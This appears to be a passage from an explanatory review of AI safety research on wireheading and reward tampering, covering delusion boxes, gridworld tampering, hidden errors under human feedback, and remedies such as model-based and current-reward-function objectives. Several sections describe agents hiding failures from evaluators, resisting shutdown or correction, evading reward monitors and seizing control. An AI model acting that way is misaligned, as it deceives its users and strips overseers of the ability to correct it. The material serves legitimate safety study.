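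Researchers can test whether a particular network uses a model by running experiments on its internal workings, as they did with the Sokoban network.

### What training on reward leaves out

Developers who want an AI to have a faithful model of the world have to choose what to train it on. One view is that training on reward is enough, because good actions require good knowledge. Another is that reward teaches a network only what its policy needs, so a faithful model has to come from training the network to predict observations. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a 2026 study, compares the two approaches on TurboSens, a simulated aircraft engine.

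The engine has two hidden conditions, the gradual wear of its parts and the buildup of dust and deposits on them, known as fouling. Fouling masks the wear in the noisy sensor readings, and the agent can clear it through maintenance. The simulator records the engine's true condition, so the researchers could check what each network's internal representation contained.

They trained one network with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that rewards good maintenance decisions. They trained another with JEPA, which learns by predicting parts of the stream of observations in a compressed form. Each network learned a different part of the truth:

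| Training | Fouling | Wear |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (PPO) | Tracked | Discarded |
| Prediction (JEPA) | Ignored | Recovered better |

The reward-trained network tracked the fouling because its policy had to react to it. This fits Nayebi's argument that tasks select for agents that represent the distinctions the tasks test. But training on prediction did not produce a complete model either, so these results don't show that predicting observations is the better method overall.

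The researchers got the best results by using the methods in sequence. They used prediction to train the part of the network that interprets the sensors, froze that part, and then used reward to train a policy on top of it. This matched ordinary reward training on the standard task and recovered wear better. The frozen part could also be reused for other tasks.

The simulated engine provides a clear example of an agent that acts well without representing something important about its world, though one simulation can't establish how large AI systems learn. If developers wanted the agent to minimise wear, the reward-trained network would contain little information about wear for that objective to refer to. The combined network does represent wear, but its policy may not use that information. It earned no more reward on the standard task than the reward-trained network, which had discarded the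 information. For wear to be part of a model-based objective, the agent would also have to predict how its actions affect wear and choose actions based on those predictions.

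## What would an AI do if its objective were a function of its sensor inputs?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgements instead of a hand-written score. A person watched two short video clips of a robot's behaviour and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to these choices and used reinforcement learning to train the robot to score well on it. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

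The robot's reward depended only on the video, where a hand in front of the object looked like a grasp, so training reinforced the apparent grasp and could not favour a real one over it. The robot probably had no plan to fool anyone. A system that could plan might deliberately look for opportunities to do so, and theorists were already studying that possibility before 2017.

### AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser

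Much of the theory starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step AIXI receives an observation that includes a reward, and it chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward. The environment is unknown, so AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*L*), which favours simple explanations. AIXI then discards every program that would have produced a different history from the one it has seen.

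Suppose two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. If an action would earn 0.9 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, its expected reward is 8/9 × 0.9 = 0.8. AIXI would choose it over an action that earned 0.7 under both. AIXI also takes later rewards into account, so it may explore to learn more about its environment, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains.

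No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts "Universal AI", the theory that grew out of this work, at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence. If AIXI would falsify its own inputs, greater intelligence alone will not stop other reward maximisers from doing so.

AIXI's objective is observation-based, because it scores a history by the rewards in it. According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. AIXI could easily represent such a plan, since an environment in which some action produces endless high rewards is just another program. It has more trouble with plans that involve itself because, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*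 (2025) points out, the original AIXI models itself as outside its environment, where nothing can overwrite its policy.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) made the argument more precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by placing a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. Along with its ordinary action, the agent sends the box a small program, and the box applies this program to each observation before the agent receives it. At first the program passes everything on unchanged. An agent that maximises received reward could replace it with one that always reports the maximum reward of 1.

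The agent doesn't know in advance whether such a box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Trying to use the box earns 1 if the box is there and at least 0 if it isn't. Honest work earns *r* if the box is there and at most 1 if it isn't. So

value of using the box ≥ *P*

value of not using it ≤ *rP* + (1 − *P*)

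The agent will certainly use the box once *P* is greater than *rP* + (1 − *P*), which simplifies to

*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

If honest work earns 0.8 on average, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

| Probability that the box exists | Using the box earns at least | Not using it earns at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

An agent that earns 0.99 honestly has to be about 99% sure that the box exists before it switches, so doing well at the task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. The agent may also switch much earlier, because both bounds rest on assumptions unfavourable to the box. If the agent would lose almost no reward by trying the box, even a small chance that it exists could be enough to make the agent try it.

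People often call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves and neglected to eat. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that theorists have discussed the problem extensively but that few experiments have demonstrated it.

Ring and Orseau consider three other kinds of agent. A goal-seeking agent wants its observations to show, as soon as possible, that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the agent needs 10 steps to actually reach the goal but could fake the right observations in 4. If faking works with probability *P*, it is worth at least *P* × 2⁻⁴, while actually reaching the goal is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent will use the box if *P* is above 2⁻⁶, or about 1.6%. A prediction-seeking agent wants to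 predict its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to produce an endless, predictable sequence.

A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. The agent may try the box to learn what it does, but after that the box only returns what the agent's own program produces and hides the more complicated world. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that this agent won't use the box consistently, and suggest such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas people want AI to do many different things. A knowledge-seeking robot would have no reason to clean a floor unless it expected to learn something from it.

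Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard confirms that the arguments are not complete proofs. Their claim about knowledge-seeking agents, for example, covers only an ideal agent that already knows its environment. The calculation for reward maximisers is simple enough to check by hand, and Hibbard points out that it doesn't rely on AIXI's way of weighting programs. But Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. They also assume that it maximises the reward it receives, which may not be true of a network that developers have merely trained with reward.

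### Changing the reward function or its inputs

A real system has no delusion box, but it may be able to achieve the same effect in several ways. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it changes the program that calculates the reward, or interferes with the feedback that people use to correct that program. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but corrupts the information it receives. For example, a self-driving car might discover a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

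Everitt and colleagues illustrate both with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The intended reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In one version, two squares hold the rewards for a diamond and for a rock. Each reward is either +1 or −1, and the agent flips its sign by stepping on its square. The rewards start out wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and the agent can correct them by visiting the square that represents the user.

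Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks:

| What the agent does | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the wrong settings and brings both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Visits the user and brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Sets both rewards to +1 and brings everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard reinforcement-learning agent that finds the best policy sets both rewards to +1 and brings everything.

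In the version with fake diamonds, the reward function works properly, but the reward is the number of diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time. When it steps on a special square, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

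An agent can also get undeserved reward without tampering. If the reward function mistakenly gives a useless state a high score, the agent can go there. The robot hand is close to the boundary between this and tampering. The camera worked normally and accurately showed what was in front of it, but the hand broke the usual connection between appearing to hold an object and holding it. Everitt and colleagues count this kind of change as input tampering if it goes beyond the variation the designers intended, and give the example of an agent that puts a picture in front of the camera.

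They use diagrams of cause and effect, which can show that an agent has no incentive to do something but can't prove that it has one, so they conclude only that a standard agent *may* have a reason to tamper. They also assume that the agent acts in the same environment where its rewards are computed. An agent has less opportunity to tamper if developers collect the data first and calculate the rewards later on a machine it can't reach.

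### Shared and separate sensors

An agent that falsifies its sensors may lose information it needs. Suppose the cleaning robot runs for 100 steps with a single camera, which provides both its reward and its view of the room. If it cleans, it receives a reward of about 0.95 per step. If it covers the lens, it receives 1.00 per step but can't find its charger, so its battery runs out after 20 steps and the reward stops.

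Now suppose a separate camera on the ceiling provides the reward. The robot can cover that camera and still use its own to find the charger.

| Source of the reward | Total for cleaning | Total for covering the reward camera |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own camera | 95 | 20 |
| A separate ceiling camera | 95 | 100 |

Everitt and colleagues therefore expect a stronger incentive to tamper when the agent and the reward function use different observations. But developers may want a separate camera for the reward function, so that a fault in the robot doesn't also corrupt its score. A shared camera doesn't reliably prevent tampering, because the robot could cover the lens and uncover it whenever it needed to look for the charger.

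A reward maximiser can use the delusion box as if its reward came from a separate sensor. It can have the box change only the reward and pass on everything else, so it still sees the world and can plan. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to use the box to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau compare these agents to human drug users, who also lose touch with the world.

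### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Human evaluators are also separate sensors, and they often see much less than the system they are judging. A ChatGPT user, for example, may rate an answer without seeing the web pages that the model read to produce it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback in cases like this, where the policy can see the full state of the world but the human sees only observations and forms beliefs about what happened. Standard training assumes that the human saw everything, so it favours the policy whose results look best to the human.

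For any policy, the difference between how good its results look and how good they are comes from two kinds of error:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better to a human evaluator than the truly best policy but is worse. The evaluator must then overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best policy. Lang and colleagues call increased overestimation *deceptive inflation*, and they call reduced underestimation at the expense of true value *overjustification*. They prove that at least one must occur if each state always produces the same observation.

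In one of their examples, an AI assistant is supposed to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package from Nvidia. The human sees only a log. The assistant can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a setting that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the human can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

Suppose half of all installations succeed. A success is worth 2, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2 and skipping CUDA 0. If the log is silent, the human thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, and so values it at 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2.

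| Policy | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | −0.2 | 0 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.9 | 0 |

Training would teach the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, showing errors looks better only if the human thinks a silent log is more likely than not to mean a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues simulated this example with a range of values, and the assistant's behaviour changed exactly where their theory predicted.

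Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, the assistant installs NumPy, a Python package, which normally prints nothing to the log if it succeeds. If the human tends to assume that no output means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print a long log that the human would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

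Developers could try to correct for what the human can't see, but this doesn't always work. A successful CUDA installation looks the same to the human whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Developers therefore can't learn from the feedback how much the human would value each kind of success, even if they know exactly how the human forms beliefs. For example, a reward function that gives an enormous bonus for succeeding while set to hide errors fits all the data. When Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated cases, it produced the best policy in three.

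The result applies whether or not the assistant is an optimiser, because training alone can select behaviour that looks good. But it assumes that the human doesn't know which policy is producing the results. A perfect reasoner who knew the policy and the environment could accurately estimate the policy's average value without looking at the log. Real evaluators know only part of this, and they can learn to distrust a log that shows no errors once they have caught an assistant hiding them.

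### Learning what the reward is for

So far, the agent's objective has been the reward itself. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. People send it a high reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to determine what. It may conclude that the sending of the reward is what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because a reward arrived every time the agent learned that something good had happened.

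Suppose a chip calculates the cleaning robot's reward from its camera image, and the robot has two hypotheses. One is that the reward depends on the floor, and the other is that it depends on the number the chip sends. Both predict 0.95 per step for cleaning. The robot could test them by covering its lens for one step. The floor hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.60 for that step, and the chip hypothesis predicts 1.00.

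If the robot will run for 1,000 steps and the chip hypothesis is right, covering the lens gains 0.05 on every step, or 50 in total. If the floor hypothesis is right, the test costs 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and the robot goes back to cleaning. The test is worthwhile if the probability *p* of the chip hypothesis satisfies

50*p* > 0.35(1 − *p*)

which is true for any probability above about 0.7%. A robot that looked only three steps ahead would gain at most 0.15, so it would need a probability above 70%. This is why Cohen and colleagues consider short-sighted agents as one possible remedy.

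Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends the six assumptions behind the paper and discusses how each might fail:

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human | It does well without asking where reward comes from |
| It rationally weighs the costs and benefits of learning more | Its designers make it pessimistic, or keep it close to imitating people |
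| It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the reward signal | It knows only a small artificial world, such as a chessboard |
| It can test that hypothesis cheaply | It looks only a short way ahead, or has stopped learning |
| It can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | People physically seal it off together with its operator |
| It can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win | AI never becomes that capable |

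The most common objection is that training an agent with reward doesn't make reward its goal. A chess program can collect a lot of reward just by trying to win at chess. Cohen accepts this for chess but argues that it doesn't extend to agents that must learn new tasks quickly. If an agent gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, it has to use the score to work out what counts as success. It must therefore be able to form and act on theories about where reward comes from, and Cohen expects it to try this strategy in other settings because it works.

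The critics reply that humans also learn new games without spending their lives maximising dopamine, the brain chemical often compared to reward. Cohen answers that humans have many innate desires, which an agent trained only by reinforcement learning would lack. But the video-game argument shows only that a capable agent must be able to learn from reward. Such an agent could treat the score as evidence about what its users want, much as a student treats a mark as evidence about whether an essay is good. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models do pursue reward.

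The assumption about bias looks weakest for specialised systems. A program that has only dealt with chess positions has no reason to consider the hypothesis that reward comes from a memory cell in a computer. Developers can often turn a useful problem into a small artificial world of this kind, as they did for AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Cohen thinks they will do this less as AI improves, because a very advanced agent could find such problems for itself and would be more useful if it dealt with the real world directly.

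Cohen also doubts that tampering with the reward function would be a problem for agents that plan with a model. If programmers give such an agent its reward function, the agent doesn't have to learn a model of that function, so it never has to consider that its actions could change the function. But it would still have a reason to tamper with the function's inputs.

### Why such an agent need not be passive

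An agent that can give itself perfect rewards would still have a reason to make sure they continued. Suppose it would get a reward of 1 on each of the next 1,000 steps, but there is a 10% chance that people will discover the tampering after 100 steps and switch it off. If it does nothing about this risk, its expected total reward is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910. Preventing the shutdown would raise that to 1,000. Since its reward no longer depends on doing its task, it can devote all its other actions to protecting that reward.

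Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion by making the agent's own code part of the environment, where something else can change it. In their simplest case, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its reward to 0. The original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step until its code changes, so the policy that maximises its reward is also the one that best preserves its code. To use the box undisturbed, an agent may first look for a safe state, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

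Bengio and colleagues add that even the prospect of future tampering would give an agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people, because it would have to behave well until it could take control of its reward. Cohen argues that an off switch would not help much by then, because the agent could first create a "helper" program to keep protecting the reward after the original agent had shut down. An agent could also evade monitoring for suspiciously high rewards. If developers never give a reward above 0.9 and shut the agent down whenever it expects more, an agent that knows the rule can limit itself to 0.9.

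In an article for The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. They reason that the agent can always make its reward a little safer by acquiring more resources, which people also need. In the follow-up essay, Cohen puts the risk of an existential catastrophe above 35%. Cohen reached that figure by adding up personal estimates of the chances that laws, caution or a failed assumption would prevent the catastrophe, so it is much less secure than the argument about incentives.

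Whether an agent would go from protecting its reward to taking over the world also depends on how risky a takeover attempt would be. If quiet tampering had a 98% chance of lasting, while a takeover attempt had a 95% chance of success and failure would lead to shutdown, an agent that cared only about reward would choose the tampering. Cohen's argument is about agents so capable that a takeover would be the safer choice. A less capable agent might only cover a camera and hide that it had done so, which would still leave the floor dirty and its owners misinformed.

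## Does an objective defined over the world model remove the incentive to falsify the sensors?

In 2012 Hibbard proposed an agent that first infers a model of its environment from the history of its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the states the model represents. The cleaning robot with the model-based objective was this kind of agent, and it rejected covering the lens because the floor would stay dirty. Hibbard's examples add a second reason not to falsify the sensors, since an agent usually does worse at changing or predicting the world once it can no longer see it.

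### Why the agent keeps watching

Hibbard's first example is a tiny world with three hidden variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is either true or false. At every step:

- *r* takes the value that *s* had one step earlier
- *v* takes the value that *r* had one step earlier
- *s* becomes true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true one step earlier, and false otherwise, but with probability 0.01 it flips to the opposite value

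The agent can see *s* and *v* but never *r*. It can overwrite both observations with any values, so it has a simple delusion box. At each step it guesses *r*, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

The agent first has to discover that *r* exists. As long as nothing flips, its two observations usually run through a repeating sequence of seven patterns. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to record a position in a sequence of seven. If the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption. The position must therefore depend on something the agent doesn't observe. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 simple sets of rules for three variables, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence.

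Once the agent has learned the rules, it can score 1 at every step by watching, because *r* is always a copy of the *s* it saw one step earlier. If it blinds itself, it can still use the rules to predict *r*, but it misses the random flips. A flip in *s* spreads to the other variables and affects *r* in a repeating pattern: yes, no, yes, yes, yes, no, no. So out of every seven steps the agent doesn't see, a flip at any one of four would reverse the current value of *r*.

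Let *k* be the number of unseen steps at which a flip would matter. Two flips cancel out, so the agent's prediction is right if an even number of flips happened at those steps. Each step contributes a factor of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 to the difference between the probabilities of an even and an odd number. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

P(correct guess) = (1 + 0.98^*k*) / 2

| Steps without watching | *k* | Chance of guessing *r* correctly |
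|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 35 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 200 | 0.51 |

After a few hundred steps without looking, the agent would do about as well by guessing at random. Falsifying its observations can't make up for this, because its utility depends on *r*. But missing a single step lowers its expected score by only 0.01, so if watching lowered the score by more than that, the agent would look only occasionally.

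In the second example, the agent can see the variable that matters. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one, and the agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the value one step ahead. An agent that watches is certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. Suppose we compare it with an agent that scores 1 whenever its prediction matches what it *observes*:

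| Objective | Average score for watching | Average score for overwriting the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Match the observation | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| Match the variable in the model | 0.875 | 0.50 |

The first agent can ensure its prediction is always right by writing it into its own observation. The second agent gains nothing by overwriting its observation this way, and it loses track of the variable if it does.

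Hibbard admits one exception. If the world were deterministic and the agent had learned its rules, the agent could predict everything and would gain nothing from observing. It would have no reason to falsify its sensors or to keep them. This is harmless if the agent's model is right, but an agent that is wrongly certain of its model has no reason to make the observations that could reveal the error.

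In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one causes much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. These failures are simpler, but a planner that compares many plans will tend to pick those whose results its model overestimates, so errors in the model may do more damage as it compares more plans.

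### Sensors are part of the world

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove a general rule. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a more general argument. It divides the state of the world into the condition of the agent's sensors and everything else. If utility depends only on everything else, the condition of the sensors drops out of the expected utility, and falsifying them gains the agent nothing in itself. If the condition of the sensors can change utility by at most *ε*, falsifying them gains at most *ε*.

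But a utility function over states can still depend on the sensors. "The reward counter shows 1" describes a state of the world, and a world model can represent a counter as easily as a floor. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function of this kind, and an agent that maximises it will tamper with the counter. So Hibbard's method removes the incentive only if the objective refers to the right things in the model, such as the dust rather than the image of it.

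### The model is built from sensor data too

A common objection is that the method only moves the problem, because the agent has no access to the world except through its sensors and so must compute its model from sensor data too. A commenter on an essay by Heinisch (2012), *universal agents and utility functions*, asks how a machine could tell real utility from apparent utility "when all they have to go on is sensory data".

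The objection is right that the model comes from the agent's history. Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief state only summarises that history, so a function of the history can capture any task that a function of beliefs can. For Hibbard's agent, that function is the expected utility under its belief state.

But different functions of the same history can reward different behaviour. One that depends only on the latest image rewards covering the lens, while Hibbard's also depends on the robot's actions and rewards cleaning. Someone who covered the lens without the robot noticing could still fool it, since nothing in the history would reveal the trick. The robot has no reason to cover the lens itself, because its history would include that action.

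Replacing reward with just any function of the agent's history is not enough to remove the incentive to falsify the sensors. Heinisch suggested giving AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser, a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, replied that such a function still depends only on what the agent sees and does. It could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any form of tampering the function missed. AIXI already considers every program that could be producing its observations, so Mennen proposed making utility a function of the program and the agent's actions. The agent would then score what happens inside each possible world, including the parts it can't see.

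In principle, a function of the history can rule out tampering completely. In the gridworld with the fake diamonds, Everitt and colleagues describe one that rewards the agent only for going up one square, across to the right, and no further. The agent can't exploit this function, but writing it requires knowing the solution, and anyone who knows the solution could program the route directly.

More recently, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories and proved that an optimal policy always exists. This gives designers a wider choice of objectives but no guidance on which to choose. Continuity means roughly that events in the very distant future can change the utility only slightly. Without it, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it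 at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one more step is always better, since pressing is worth 0.90 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter want a broader class of agents partly because a reward-maximising AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense. But their class still includes agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Whether an agent in this class falsifies its sensors depends on the function its designers choose.

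### Scoring with the present model or a future one

An agent whose utility depends on its beliefs could score a plan by its present beliefs or by its future ones. If the robot scores plans by its future beliefs, editing its map looks better than cleaning, because its world model becomes another sensor it can falsify. The robot could also cover the lens and delete its record of having done so. It would then take the blank image as evidence of a clean floor.

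Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* makes the same distinction for utility functions. A standard reinforcement-learning agent predicts what its evaluation system will report, so it has a reason to manipulate the report. An "observation-utility" agent instead judges possible futures with its current utility function, so a plan doesn't score higher by changing that function later.

Hibbard's note illustrates this with drug addiction. If Hibbard became addicted to methamphetamine, he might stop caring about his health and family. But he cares about them now, so he judges taking the drug by how it would affect them.

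Heinisch considered a bargain in which an agent receives maximum utility for ever but becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. An agent that scores the future with its final utility function always accepts. An agent that scores each step with the utility function it has at that step accepts if the later gain outweighs the immediate loss. Heinisch favoured the second agent, but a commenter objected that it would steer towards utility functions that were easy to satisfy.

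Another commenter suggested an agent that scores everything with its current utility function but foresees that it will later act on a different one. A two-step game in the discussion shows why this matters. The agent chooses A or B twice, and a program changes its utility function between the choices.

| Choices | Utility by the original function | Utility by the later function |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
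| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that ignores the coming change chooses A, because it expects to choose A again and get 10. After the change, it has the new function and chooses B, which is worth −1 by the original function. An agent that foresees this starts with B and ends up with 1.

The second agent plans better, but it also has a reason to stop the change. Without the change it would get 10, so it would give up as much as 9 units of utility to prevent it. The first agent would give up nothing, because it expects 10 either way.

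### Protecting the reward function

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to reward. A standard agent at step *k* tries to maximise the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), where *S*ₜ is the state at a later step *t* and Θₜ stands for the reward function in place at that step. *Current-reward-function optimisation* replaces this with the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ), so the agent scores every later state with the reward function it has at step *k*. Everitt and colleagues trace the method to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

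Consider the gridworld with one diamond and two rocks, where the reward function wrongly gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds until the agent visits the user. Scoring with the present function changes which plan is best:

| Plan | Reward by later functions | Reward by the present function | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the wrong settings and bring both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Visit the user and bring the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
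| Set both rewards to +1 and bring everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The agent no longer has a reason to set both rewards to +1. But if it foresees how a new reward function would change its behaviour, its best plan is to avoid the user and bring the rocks, so it pursues the wrong goal even though it leaves the reward function alone.

Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider agents that ignore later changes to their reward function and plan as if the present one would guide all their future actions. Such an agent sets out to collect rocks and makes no effort to avoid the user. Once it has passed the user, its reward function is correct and it collects the diamond. The method comes from earlier research on agents that people can safely interrupt. Its disadvantage is that the agent can behave inconsistently. For example, it might spend a long time pushing rocks into the goal area and then have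 to push them out again.

The guarantees depend on assumptions that could fail in practice:

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Others can read the function, so the agent changes it to convince them that it will cooperate |
| The reward for a state doesn't depend on which reward function is in place at that time | The present function itself gives reward for having a different function later |
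| The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop | The user's reaction to a change would tell the agent something useful |

If all three assumptions hold, an agent that foresees changes to its reward function can have only one reason to influence that function, which is to preserve it. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence it, even if only the first two assumptions hold. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two types depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that users can correct the function. They also cite analyses suggesting that some common training methods may already favour one type. Q-learning tends to ignore later changes, according to these analyses, while some variants of a similar method called SARSA take them into account.

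Hibbard proves a related result for agents that can rewrite their own policies. Such an agent will never change its utility function if the environment can't read or alter its program and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. It judges each possible new policy by its current utility function, and its current policy is already the best by that standard. The proof doesn't require a model-based objective, so an agent that maximises its sensor readings would keep that goal too.

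### When belief-based rewards work

An agent with a belief-based reward also has a reason to protect its model from being replaced. Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2, and the agent's model stores a 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1). A new model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that treats the first number as the probability of state 1 would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

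An agent that foresees this may resist the new model, or make sure its reward function changes to match. This could make further training difficult, even if the new model is more accurate. Ordinary learning can still happen, because agents in Hibbard's framework already update their models on new observations. Agents that ignore later changes have no reason to interfere with their models, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

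Keeping the model intact is not enough to make the agent do its task. Everitt and colleagues add two conditions:

- The reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may look for situations that lead to beliefs the function misreads.
- The beliefs have to contain the facts that matter. If no observation ever reveals whether the task is done, a model that has learned only to predict observations has no reason to represent it.

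The world with the fake diamonds can satisfy the second condition. The agent sees the real diamonds before it adds any fakes, and it can later clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps it predict what it will see. This can't be taken for granted, since the reward-trained network in the aircraft-engine simulation discarded information about wear.

### Agents that are still learning their goal

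People often can't specify a goal completely, so they may want an agent to learn it. That learning makes it harder to score plans with the agent's present utility function. The essay *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone whose location it doesn't know but can find out for a small penalty.

Suppose there are two equally likely addresses, a correct delivery scores 1, and finding out which address is correct subtracts 0.1. The drone's present utility function gives 0.5 for a delivery to either address, so finding out first lowers the score to 0.4. If the drone instead uses the function it will have once it knows the address, finding out first scores 0.9, so only this future function gives it a reason to learn the address.

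But an agent that does this may try to learn whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that uses rewards as evidence about what people want. The program assigns a probability of 2/3 to a loss being worth −1 and 1/3 to a loss being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the program loses and fixes its reward sensor at +1, it will have evidence that people wanted it to lose.

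A consistency rule prevents this. For each possible reward, the agent calculates the probability that it will receive that reward after an action, and the probability that the resulting state is worth that reward, given its beliefs about the goal. It may take the action only if the two probabilities match for every reward.

| Plan | Chance of receiving +1 | Chance that the result deserves +1 | Score | Does the rule allow it? |
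|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a neutral position | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose with a working sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose with the sensor fixed at +1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | No |

Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule an action's value depends only on the states it leads to and on the agent's present beliefs about the goal. The agent can still learn about the goal from what it observes. Similarly, deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Falsifying the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes, which gives no evidence about what is inside.

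They also tested the rule in a small simulation with ten possible utility functions and four sensor settings, one of which always reported the maximum reward. A standard reward maximiser always chose that setting. Under most of the parameters they tried, the agent constrained by the rule could choose only honest settings.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, so it doesn't show that the rule works over a long series of actions. The designers also have to give the agent beliefs about the goal that match its reward predictions whenever its sensors work properly. A more serious weakness is that one of the possible goals may be a high reward reading. If that were the true goal, the reading would be correct even after tampering, so tampering can't give the agent evidence against it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent might give such goals too little probability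 to act on them, but they don't prove that it would.

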